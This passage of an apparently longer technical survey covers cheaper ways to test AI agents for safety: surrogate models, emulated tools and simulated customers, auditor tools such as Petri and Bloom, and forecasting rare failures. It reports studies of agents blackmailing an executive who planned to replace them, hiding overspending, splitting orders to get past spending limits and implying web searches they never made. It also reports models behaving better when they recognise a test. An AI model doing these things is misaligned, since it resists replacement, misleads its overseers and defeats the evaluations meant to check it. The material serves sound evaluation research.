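Adaptive Prototype Simulation was the most accurate and used 381 times fewer calls than the full run. Running time fell by much less, from nine and a half days to 27 hours, because sorting and processing ten million agents is slow even without a language model. Accuracy also fell as the savings grew. With 10,000 agents, it used about a quarter of the full run's calls, and the difference was only 0.014.

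The trained surrogate's result is less damaging to Light Society than it appears. The surrogate had plenty of data, because the 8 million calls came from an earlier full run with one million agents. But its only inputs were an agent's profile and the round number. The real model's prompt also included the previous attitudes of the agent and its neighbours. Light Society's own surrogate receives the opinions of both people in a conversation. Zheng and colleagues also gave rare attitudes extra weight in training, which tends to make a classifier predict them too often.

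A second, fairer comparison gave every method 15,500 calls for 10,000 agents. It included a surrogate that the program retrained in each round, with the agents' previous attitudes among its inputs. This surrogate differed from the full run by 0.017, compared with 0.011 for Adaptive Prototype Simulation. The gap may be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for another Adaptive Prototype Simulation run at this size was 0.011 to 0.027. A surrogate's inputs and how recently it was trained seem to matter at least as much as the choice between a surrogate and prototypes.

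### How rare acts disappear

Suppose the wholesaler's model approves a forged invoice in 2 percent of similar situations, and 10,000 agents each face such a situation. A full simulation will show about 200 approvals. A surrogate that always returns the most likely action will reject every invoice, no matter how many times it is run, even though it matches the model's action in 98 percent of cases.

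The surrogate can avoid this error by sampling. If it gives approval a probability of 2 percent, the program draws a random number for each agent to decide whether that agent approves the invoice, which again produces about 200 approvals. Light Society's table cannot do this because it stores only one answer for each combination. Guan and colleagues suggest that a small language model may be a better surrogate where the teacher's answers vary, because its answers vary too.

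Zheng and colleagues' comparison with 15,500 calls shows how much this can matter for ordinary opinions. Three of the methods divided the agents into groups and asked the real model about a sample from each group.

| What the method does with the sampled answers | Difference from the full run |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone in a group the majority answer | 0.167 |
| Reports the sampled shares, but gives unsampled agents the majority answer for the next round | 0.088 |
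| Reports the sampled shares and draws the unsampled agents' next states from them | 0.016 |

The third method also chose its samples more carefully, so drawing at random may not explain the whole improvement.

Sampling works only if the surrogate has learned the right probability. Light Society's 400,000 training decisions would include about 8,000 examples of an act that occurs in 2 percent of decisions, but only about 40 of an act that occurs once in 10,000. Itkin's 3,000 decisions would probably include no examples of the rarer act.

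The sampled acts may also occur in the wrong scenarios. For example, the model might approve forged invoices only when they carry a familiar supplier's logo, which 2 percent of them do. If the surrogate's inputs don't include the logo, it will approve a random 2 percent of all forged invoices. The total will be right, but a screen that uses the surrogate will flag the wrong scenarios.

Independent draws also make simultaneous failures look much too rare. If forty agents each have an independent 2 percent chance of approving a forged invoice, five or more will approve it in about one run in 850. But if all forty are copies of one model and receive the same invoice, they may all approve it in one run in 50. Both cases average 0.8 approvals per run, so a surrogate that matches the average could still miss the more dangerous case.

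Keeping the real model for some agents helps only partly. Step 2 of Adaptive Prototype Simulation protects agents with unusual profiles, but an agent with an ordinary profile can also do something unusual. Zheng and colleagues point out that the agents a program never queries could all behave in the opposite way to the ones it queries, without some assumption that similar agents behave similarly. The audit gives some protection, but in the run with ten million agents it covered only about 5,200 per round. If an audit of that size were spread evenly and found no harmful acts, then by the rule of three almost 6,000 agents could still commit them.

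### Opinions, averages and harmful acts

These experiments mostly measured how many agents hold an opinion, or averages such as the correlation between unemployment and inflation. None of the surrogates had to reproduce an attack that spreads from agent to agent, or agents that secretly fix prices. The simulated agents chose among a few fixed answers or set a number, whereas a deployed agent writes emails and uses tools, and its most harmful action may not be on any list of options. Zheng and colleagues also had the real model always give its most likely answer, so even their full run could not show behaviour that appears only when the model samples its answers, as deployed models often do.

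The debate simulations by He and colleagues are closer to a deliberate attack, but language models play every participant. In the debate on capitalism, 80 AI agents raised the share of simulated people on their side by 33 percentage points, while 80 agents arguing against feminism gained half a point. This difference suggests that a surrogate for such attacks would need training on each topic.

Surrogates are most useful to the wholesaler for the agents it is not currently investigating. It could use surrogates to generate routine orders for thirty-five agents and run the five suspect agents on the real model, which would cut calls to that model by seven eighths. Light Society can already divide decisions between a surrogate and a full model, but it uses preset weights, so the wholesaler would need a rule that sends risky decisions to the full model. This setup could still miss failures that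 occur only when more than those five agents behave as the real model does.

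## Emulated tools and simulated users

The substitutes in the last section replaced the agents. Testers can also keep the deployed model and replace its surroundings, using one language model to simulate the tools and another to simulate the users. This mainly saves engineering work. The wholesaler doesn't have to build a working copy of its ordering software or recruit suppliers, but it still pays full price for its agents' calls, plus the price of the emulator's calls.

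Full-model runs usually share the emulator's mistakes, so neither reruns nor a random audit will reveal them. Finding them requires comparing the emulator with real software or real people.

### A language model that plays the tools

Ruan, Dong and colleagues brought this approach to safety testing in 2023 with a system called ToolEmu. It works like this:

1. The researchers write a test case, which consists of a user's request, the tools the agent may use, and the harm that a careless agent could cause.
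2. Whenever the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 reads the tool's description and the run so far, and writes a reply that the tool might plausibly give. In an adversarial mode, it chooses replies that make a failure more likely.
3. Another language model reads the finished run and grades how risky the agent's actions were.
4. People judge whether the flagged failures could really happen.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases, and takes about 15 minutes where a real sandbox would take about 8 hours. People judged 68.8 percent of the flagged failures to be real risks.

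Li and colleagues call the other 31.2 percent a "false positive rate", but that term means the share of harmless cases that a test flags, which can be very different from the share of flags that are wrong. The wholesaler's screen flags 495 of 9,900 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of 5 percent, although 89 percent of its flags are wrong. Neither rate measures how many failures a test misses. The 68.8 percent describes only flagged failures, so using it to judge ToolEmu's recall would be another case of verification bias.

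Misses could come from what an emulator leaves out of its prompt. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, uses a fairly typical emulator. For each call, a program builds a prompt from the user's request, only the recent tool calls, the tool's name and description, and the values the agent supplied. A language model then writes a short reply, such as a status message, and the program strips out any explanation the model added. If the wholesaler's emulator also kept only recent calls, an early order could drop out of the prompt, and the emulated software might then report that none of the budget had been spent.

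An emulator that has only a tool's description also has to guess how the real tool responds when something goes wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) measures how much this matters for 14 tools in Lark, a workplace app. It compares programs based on the real tools' observed behaviour with a simulation based on the documentation alone. The researchers took 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful and half failed. For each one, they reconstructed the real system's state just before the interaction, loaded it into the simulation, and compared the simulated reply with the real one. By two measures of text similarity, replies from the programs based on observed behaviour were roughly three times as close to the real ones. The documentation-only version tended to return generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes.

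The wording of an error message can determine whether a failure appears. If the real ordering software rejects an order with a message that it exceeds the limit of $5,000 per order, the agent learns that two smaller orders would go through. If the emulator reports only that the request failed, the agent may give up, and the tester never sees it split the order. To measure how often this happens, the tester would have to check whether the agent fails in the same scenarios with the real and emulated tools, because the similarity of the tools' replies can't show it.

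*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests emulators one step at a time. It uses recordings of an agent's actions in programmed environments, where the program supplies the correct reply and new state for each step, and compares a language model's predictions with these. The score is objective, but an emulator that does well on single steps can still do poorly on long runs. If an emulator gets 98 percent of steps right and its errors are independent, it would complete a 50-step run without a mistake only 36 percent of the time.

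Li and colleagues also claim that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour, citing OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in isolated containers and reports unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 percent of vulnerable tasks. ToolEmu's figure is 23.9 percent. The claim may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the two tests use different tasks and models, and 23.9 percent was the result for ToolEmu's safest agent. A fair test would run the same agent on the same tasks with emulated and real tools, and count the failures that appear only with the real ones, as Sorokin and colleagues did with driving simulators.

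### Simulated customers and real ones

Researchers have come closer to a fair test for simulated users. The two main studies use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must make the right changes to a shop's or airline's database while talking to a customer, who is normally played by a language model.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4 percent with people but only 22.2 percent with the most lenient simulated customer. Even if every failure with that simulated customer also occurs with people, testing with it would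 find at most 61 percent of the failures that occur with people (its recall).

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than human ones. They tended to volunteer all the relevant details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
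| contain polite phrases | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or simulate users did no better. The agent did worse with these four than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this is because the models were bad at following the task instructions. The researchers also told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

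Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied fewer tasks but a wider range of people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first measured how much an agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on 115 retail tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did.

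The comparison with people used 18 tasks. Each had been run five times with a simulated customer, and three came from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The simulated average was therefore 50 percent by design. The American participants' average of 45.2 percent looks close, but at individual levels the difference averaged 15 percentage points. People succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where the simulated customer never succeeded, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time. These errors partly cancel in the overall average, so a tester who compared only the averages would miss them.

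Some of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so the group with no successes is bound to include some tasks that are difficult but not impossible. This selection effect can't easily explain the gap at the 60 percent level. The same pair of models averaged about 68 percent success across all the retail tasks, so chance in the selection should, if anything, have raised people's results there above 60 percent.

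The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People misunderstand their instructions, leave things out and follow requests only partly. An agent that can't cope with this will look better in simulation than it is. The agent also took unnecessary actions in 5.6 percent of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 7.6 to 13.3 percent with people, depending on the group. For the wholesaler, an unnecessary action could be an order that nobody wanted.

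Simulated customers represented some people worse than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average difference from the simulated results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A pipeline that uses one standard simulated user could therefore miss failures that mainly affect speakers of African American Vernacular English.

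Conversations with real customers still have to be graded. τ-bench passes or fails each conversation by automatically checking whether the final database is correct. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people considered 70.6 percent of the failed conversations successful, and 33 percent of the passed ones failures or only partial successes. Customers may be wrong too, for example if they are happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The wholesaler can likewise check the orders or ask its staff, and the two methods will produce different lists of failures.

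### Whether agents keep their ranking

A tester who only needs to choose between agents can tolerate a simulated user that is too lenient, as long as it is equally lenient towards every agent. The studies above can't show whether the leniency is equal, because each used only one agent when comparing simulated customers with people.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this with nine agents that build things such as web apps, games and logos. From 351 real sessions, they wrote profiles of each user's goals, requirements and manner. Six simulated users then repeated the sessions with the agents. A language model labelled each user reaction, for example as accepting or rejecting the work, and the researchers ranked the agents by these reactions. They compared this ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

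They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best simulated user put 30 of them in the right order and 6 in the wrong one, for a τ of 0.67. Another, based on Claude Sonnet 5, put 10 in the wrong order, for a τ of 0.44. These numbers may be somewhat too high, because the same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so its biases affect both rankings.

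The researchers also scored how closely each simulated user resembled real ones, both as a group and individually.

| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Resemblance as a group | Resemblance to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
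| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

All scores are out of 100. Among these six simulated users, how closely each one resembled people as a group had no relation to how well it ranked the agents. The one that ranked them best was only average at resembling individuals. Six is a small sample, but testers shouldn't assume that more lifelike simulated users will rank agents better.

Simulated users can make a ranking go wrong. In one pair of sessions, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images and the other delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user had complained that an app was "just like not updating", while the simulated user found the programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it.

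Checks on simulated users often fail to catch such problems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten defects, one at a time, such as approving broken work, forgetting requirements or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten, and none detected favouritism. One set did worse than chance at detecting users who approved broken work. Its best measure scored groups of normal simulated users higher than groups told to approve broken work in only 1 percent of comparisons.

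The researchers' checks detected all ten defects, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers designed both the checks and the defects. Their group measures detected the approval of broken work when every simulated user approved it, but did no better than chance when half of them did. To find out whether simulated users let bad work pass, a tester should probably include some work known to be bad and count how often the users accept it.

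Other results suggest that some conclusions hold when a different model simulates the user. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do better when a person takes part in the task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, help from a simulated person improved both of the benchmark's measures by nearly 20 points, averaged over three alternative models playing the person. All three models helped, though they behaved differently. The benchmark does not establish that real people would also help.

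The simulated setting may also matter less than the kind of danger being tested. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The models ranked similarly across four of its simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency, with τ between 0.76 and 0.92. But their rankings on four safety benchmarks were unrelated. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things, and the safest on AgentDojo. One of the four benchmarks could barely distinguish the models, since its attacks failed every time on ten of the twelve. Still, the wholesaler would probably learn more by adding forged invoices to its scenarios than by making its suppliers' emails more natural.

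Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a form of tiered testing. Testers first use simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks. They then repeat a smaller set with real people as the users, covering every domain and both easy and hard cases, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Choosing the smaller set without regard to the simulated results would also make it an audit of the simulation.

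### Tools that invent the scenarios

In the experiments so far, people wrote the tasks. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, leaves most of this to a language model:

1. The tester writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the purchasing agent hides overspending from its manager".
2. A model called the *auditor* makes up the details and talks to the model under test, playing both the users and the tools. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
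3. A third model, the *judge*, scores the transcript for deception and other kinds of worrying behaviour.
4. People read the transcripts with the worst scores.

This is a two-tier pipeline in which human readers are the expensive tier. A transcript that the judge wrongly scores as harmless will probably never reach a reader, which is the usual problem with tiers. The auditor adds another problem because it chooses which situations to try, with only rough guidance from the instruction.

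Anthropic first used Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models. Some agents reported their employer's "wrongdoing" to outsiders even when it was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They may have been responding more to a familiar storyline than to any actual harm. If so, artificial scenarios can also produce false alarms, and rerunning the scenario with the same model won't remove them.

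Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one behaviour at a time. The tester describes the behaviour, and Bloom then runs four stages. The first works out what to look for, the second invents scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour, the third runs them with a model playing the users and tools, and the fourth scores the transcripts. Bloom writes new scenarios for each evaluation, so a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list of them, but the tester has to keep the settings the same to compare two models fairly.

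To validate Bloom, Anthropic compared judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Anthropic also instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways and checked whether Bloom could tell them from an ordinary model. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten behaviors, and in the tenth case the ordinary model behaved in much the same way. This second test comes closer to measuring recall, because the testers knew the failures in advance. But a model told to misbehave probably does so more often and more openly than one that misbehaves without being told to.

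Suppose the conversation in such an audit has 30 rounds, and in each round the auditor and the agent both write 500 tokens and re-read everything so far, which is about 15,000 tokens on average. At the earlier price for Astra, each call costs 14 cents, so the 60 calls cost $8.40, and the judge adds about 30 cents. The total is nearly as much as the wholesaler's run with forty agents over eight short rounds. The auditor accounts for half of the conversation's cost, so a cheaper auditor would lower it, but might be worse at inventing convincing suppliers.

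### Models that recognise a test

Even if an emulator gets every price and error message right, the agent may be able to tell that it is in a test. The company might have an obviously invented name, or the agent might find evidence of a crime in the third email it opens. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it would in real use.

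Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 percent, compared with 92 percent for people. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but they may not think about it otherwise, or act on it.

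*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models do behave differently when they think they are being tested. In one scenario, an agent reading a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was a test.

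That is a large difference, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had said, so belief may not explain all of it. A model that is about to refuse might also be more likely to comment that the scenario looks artificial. In 2025, Anthropic tested this more directly by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these interventions increased misbehaviour, which suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

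The effect on a measured failure rate is simple to calculate. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents hides overspending in 30 percent of the runs it takes for real and in 3 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.4%.

If better emulation reduced recognition to 40 percent, the measured rate would rise to 19.2 percent even though the agent had not changed. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

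In a tiered pipeline, the smaller model used for screening may be worse than the full model at noticing that a scenario is artificial. If the smaller model misbehaves in the screen, and the full model behaves well in the rerun only because it recognises the test, the tester will dismiss a real failure as a false alarm.

Petri 2.0, from January 2026, is designed to make its tests harder to recognise. A model rates the realism of the auditor's messages and tool replies so that the auditor can revise any that would reveal the test. Bloom's judge can also score realism. Both tools rely on a language model's rating, and the model under test may detect cues that the rating model misses, such as every supplier writing in the same style. A tester can count how often the agent mentions being in a test, but a low count doesn't prove that the agent hasn't recognised it.

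### Replaying real conversations

Another way to make a test look real is to build it from real conversations. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to do this in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. They take past conversations with identifying details removed, delete the model's last reply, have a new model write its own, and grade the result. Because the messages come from a real user, the new model has little to recognise as artificial.

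The method found behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched the web. Because the conversations are a sample of actual use, testers can also estimate how often a failure will occur after release, which they can't do with scenarios designed to provoke the failure.

Replaying a whole run is harder. Once the new agent does something different from the old one, the recorded replies no longer fit, and the tester needs an emulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues handle this by giving the simulated user a profile of the original person, but the simulated user can still drift. In one replay, the original user had chosen alternate history as the subject of a YouTube channel, but the simulated user wanted internet mysteries. This replay got full marks on two of the earlier checks.

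*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions from the middle, using a simulated version of each original participant to continue the session with three different agents. The real participants predict which agent will do best, read the three replays, mark the messages their simulated selves wrote, and rank the agents again. Some changed their ranking, and some found their simulated selves more formal or wordier than they were. This is a good way to check a simulated user because the participants know what they would have said, but they are still judging conversations they didn't have.

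The wholesaler could replay its old purchasing emails, which contain real typing errors, scanned invoices and perhaps a few forgeries, but it would learn little about situations its staff never faced. Its suppliers may also write differently once they know an agent reads their messages, and a fraudster who has studied the new agents will send invoices unlike any in the archive.

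## Predicting rare failures from smaller models and smaller samples

Replaying an old email still takes a full-model run, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 orders probably won't appear in a few thousand runs. To try to avoid most full runs, the wholesaler could test a smaller or older model and assume that the deployed model fails in the same cases. Or it could run the deployed model on a modest sample and extrapolate to the number of orders it expects.

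### Smaller models from the same family

Models from one family share a design and much of their training, so they may share weaknesses. *CritICL* (2026) reports that reasoning errors were consistent across sizes within a family and offers the shared design and training as a plausible but unproven explanation. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, cites experiments in which researchers developed a change to a small model's internal activity and applied it to a larger model. The transferred change's effect was usually within 5 to 10 percent of the effect of a change made for the larger model. Fixes developed on a small model can therefore work on a larger one, but the two models may still fail on different requests.

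Direct comparisons of unsafe behaviour give conflicting results. *SSP-Bench* (2026) counted unsafe answers, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) counted refusals, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Behaviour | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
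| Unsafe answers, Gemma 3 | 6.2% (1 billion) | 14.5% (27 billion) |
| Requests that an agent did not refuse, Gemma | 63% (1 billion) | 27% (27 billion) |
| Sycophancy score, Gemini 2.5 | 1.71 (Flash) | 1.94 (Pro) |
| Sycophancy score, Gemini 3.0 | 1.53 (Flash) | 1.46 (Pro) |

The failure rates in the first row limit what a screen could achieve. Even if the largest Gemma 3 failed on every request that the smallest failed on, the smallest would flag only 43 percent of the largest one's failures (6.2 / 14.5). If the two models' failures were unrelated, it would flag about 6 percent. A tester has to compare the models request by request to find out which figure is closer to the truth. The largest model often wrote a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. When asked how to exploit a colleague's feelings to shift blame, the smallest model refused, while the largest warned against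 it and then explained how.

In the second row, the smaller model is less safe. Running Gemma as an agent lowered its refusal rate at every size compared with calling it directly, by 57 percentage points for the smallest model and 23 for the largest. A tester with only the smallest model would have found a real problem but overestimated its size in the largest model.

The Gemini scores show why past differences between models are a poor basis for correcting a screen's scores. In generation 2.5, Pro scored 0.23 higher than Flash. Adding that difference to Flash's score in the next generation predicts 1.76 for Pro, but Pro scored 1.46.

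A small model can look harmless partly because it is incompetent, as with the purchasing agent that needed ten steps to get around its spending limit. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models that plan a robot's actions. Larger models produced more workable plans, but a measure of safety intention stayed between 38 and 57 percent at all sizes. The share of plans that were safe was close to the share that were workable multiplied by this measure. If half of all workable plans are safe, a small model that produces workable plans in 40 percent of tasks gives the robot a dangerous one in 20 percent of tasks. A large model that produces workable plans in 90 percent of tasks does so in 45 percent.

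A smaller model may be more useful for finding dangerous kinds of situations than for finding individual failures. *FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether agents use more privileges than a task needs, found that three kinds of ambiguous request raised failure rates in all five model families it covered. If the wholesaler's screening model often oversteps when instructions are ambiguous, the wholesaler should run a sample of ambiguous scenarios in full, including ones the screening model handled well.

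### The previous model as a guide

One advantage of an older model over a smaller one is that its developer has records of how it behaved in service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such records are at OpenAI. They predicted GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour both by assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model and by replaying old conversations, the method described earlier.

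Replay was closer than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and overall it was not significantly better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Old rates are therefore a good guide to behaviour that stays the same, but a tester doesn't know in advance which behaviour will change.

Records from an earlier model cannot predict a failure that is new in its successor, such as GPT-5.1's misleading use of its browser as a calculator. Running the new model can also give a poor estimate. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of this behavior per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real service.

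### Failures that one answer does not show

Small and large models also differ in how many times they answer the same question before they fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. For each request, they took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Harmful in the single answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
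|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Suppose a tester uses the smaller Llama to screen requests for the larger one. With one answer per request, the smaller model flags 52 of the 313 requests. The larger model eventually gives a harmful answer to about 232, so the screen's recall is at most 22 percent. With 10,000 answers per request, the smaller model flags all but one or two of the requests, so recall is almost perfect but the screen rules out almost nothing.

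*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also finds that testing one answer per request misses more of the risk in stronger, more safety-trained models. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of safety. The tester needs to know how likely each request is to cause a failure, and the second shortcut starts from those probabilities.

### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case among many queries from a much smaller sample. Their method works like this:

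1. For each query in the sample, estimate the *elicitation probability*, *p*, which is the chance that the model's output shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, predicts roughly straight lines for the upper tails of many distributions.
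4. To project to *n* queries, find the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*, and so *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of *b*. The version here follows from the line before it.

Suppose the wholesaler measures 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from its normal business. On the fitted line, one scenario in 100 has at least a 0.01 percent chance of overspending, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 percent chance. These two points give *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. Every tenfold increase in the number of scenarios multiplies −log *p* by 0.75.

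| Scenarios | −log *p* | Projected chance that the worst one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A major advantage of this method is that it works even if nothing in the sample failed. The table describes only the worst scenario, but small risks add up across scenarios. If each of 100,000 scenarios has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues use the same fitted line to forecast this total risk.

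### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when projecting from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

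The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of this is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In absolute terms, average errors stayed below 2 percentage points.

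In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful information. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In a third test, models given different instructions chose between two actions, one of which might gain them power or keep them from being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 when no instructions in the sample had made it the more likely choice.

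Angell and colleagues made a similar projection with 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They used 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest and report that the predictions were reliable. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts, whereas real users will also make requests unlike any in the sample.

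### When the line leads to the wrong place

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the sources of forecast error. Some errors are due to chance, and these usually make the forecast too high. The tail may also curve rather than follow a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. The most dangerous error occurs when the sample lacks a rare kind of query that appears in deployment, because the forecast is then too low.

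Suppose one order in 10,000 comes with a forged invoice bearing a familiar supplier's logo, and the wholesaler's agent approves 30 percent of these. A sample of 1,000 orders has a 90 percent chance of containing none. If it does contain none, the wholesaler fits its line only to ordinary orders and projects a worst case of 2.1 percent among 100,000 orders, even though about ten of those will be forgeries. A better formula would not help, because the ordinary orders contain no information about the forgeries.

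Schwarzer and Niekum built this problem into an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret and only 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimised attacks. But the forecast also failed on prompts that nobody had designed as attacks. Using toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

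Predictions also fail when deployment queries come from a different distribution than the sample. In the password experiment, sampling only from the mildest family of prompts more than quadrupled the squared error. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases. Angell and colleagues found that even an ordinary rewording could raise the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700.

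Average failure rates in ordinary use are easier to predict. Williams and colleagues estimate that using conversations from the previous model's users would have put their estimated rates off by at most a factor of 2.5 for any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they studied. However, their method counts failures without extrapolating, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. They add that old conversations may never trigger failures that depend on tools introduced with a new model.

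Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model on many random splits of a large set of queries, penalising it whenever a small part gives a bad forecast of the worst cases in the rest. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and also made leaks much rarer. A model might learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, they drew 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained one in none. Most companies that rent a model can't use this remedy because they can't train the model.

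### Rival estimators

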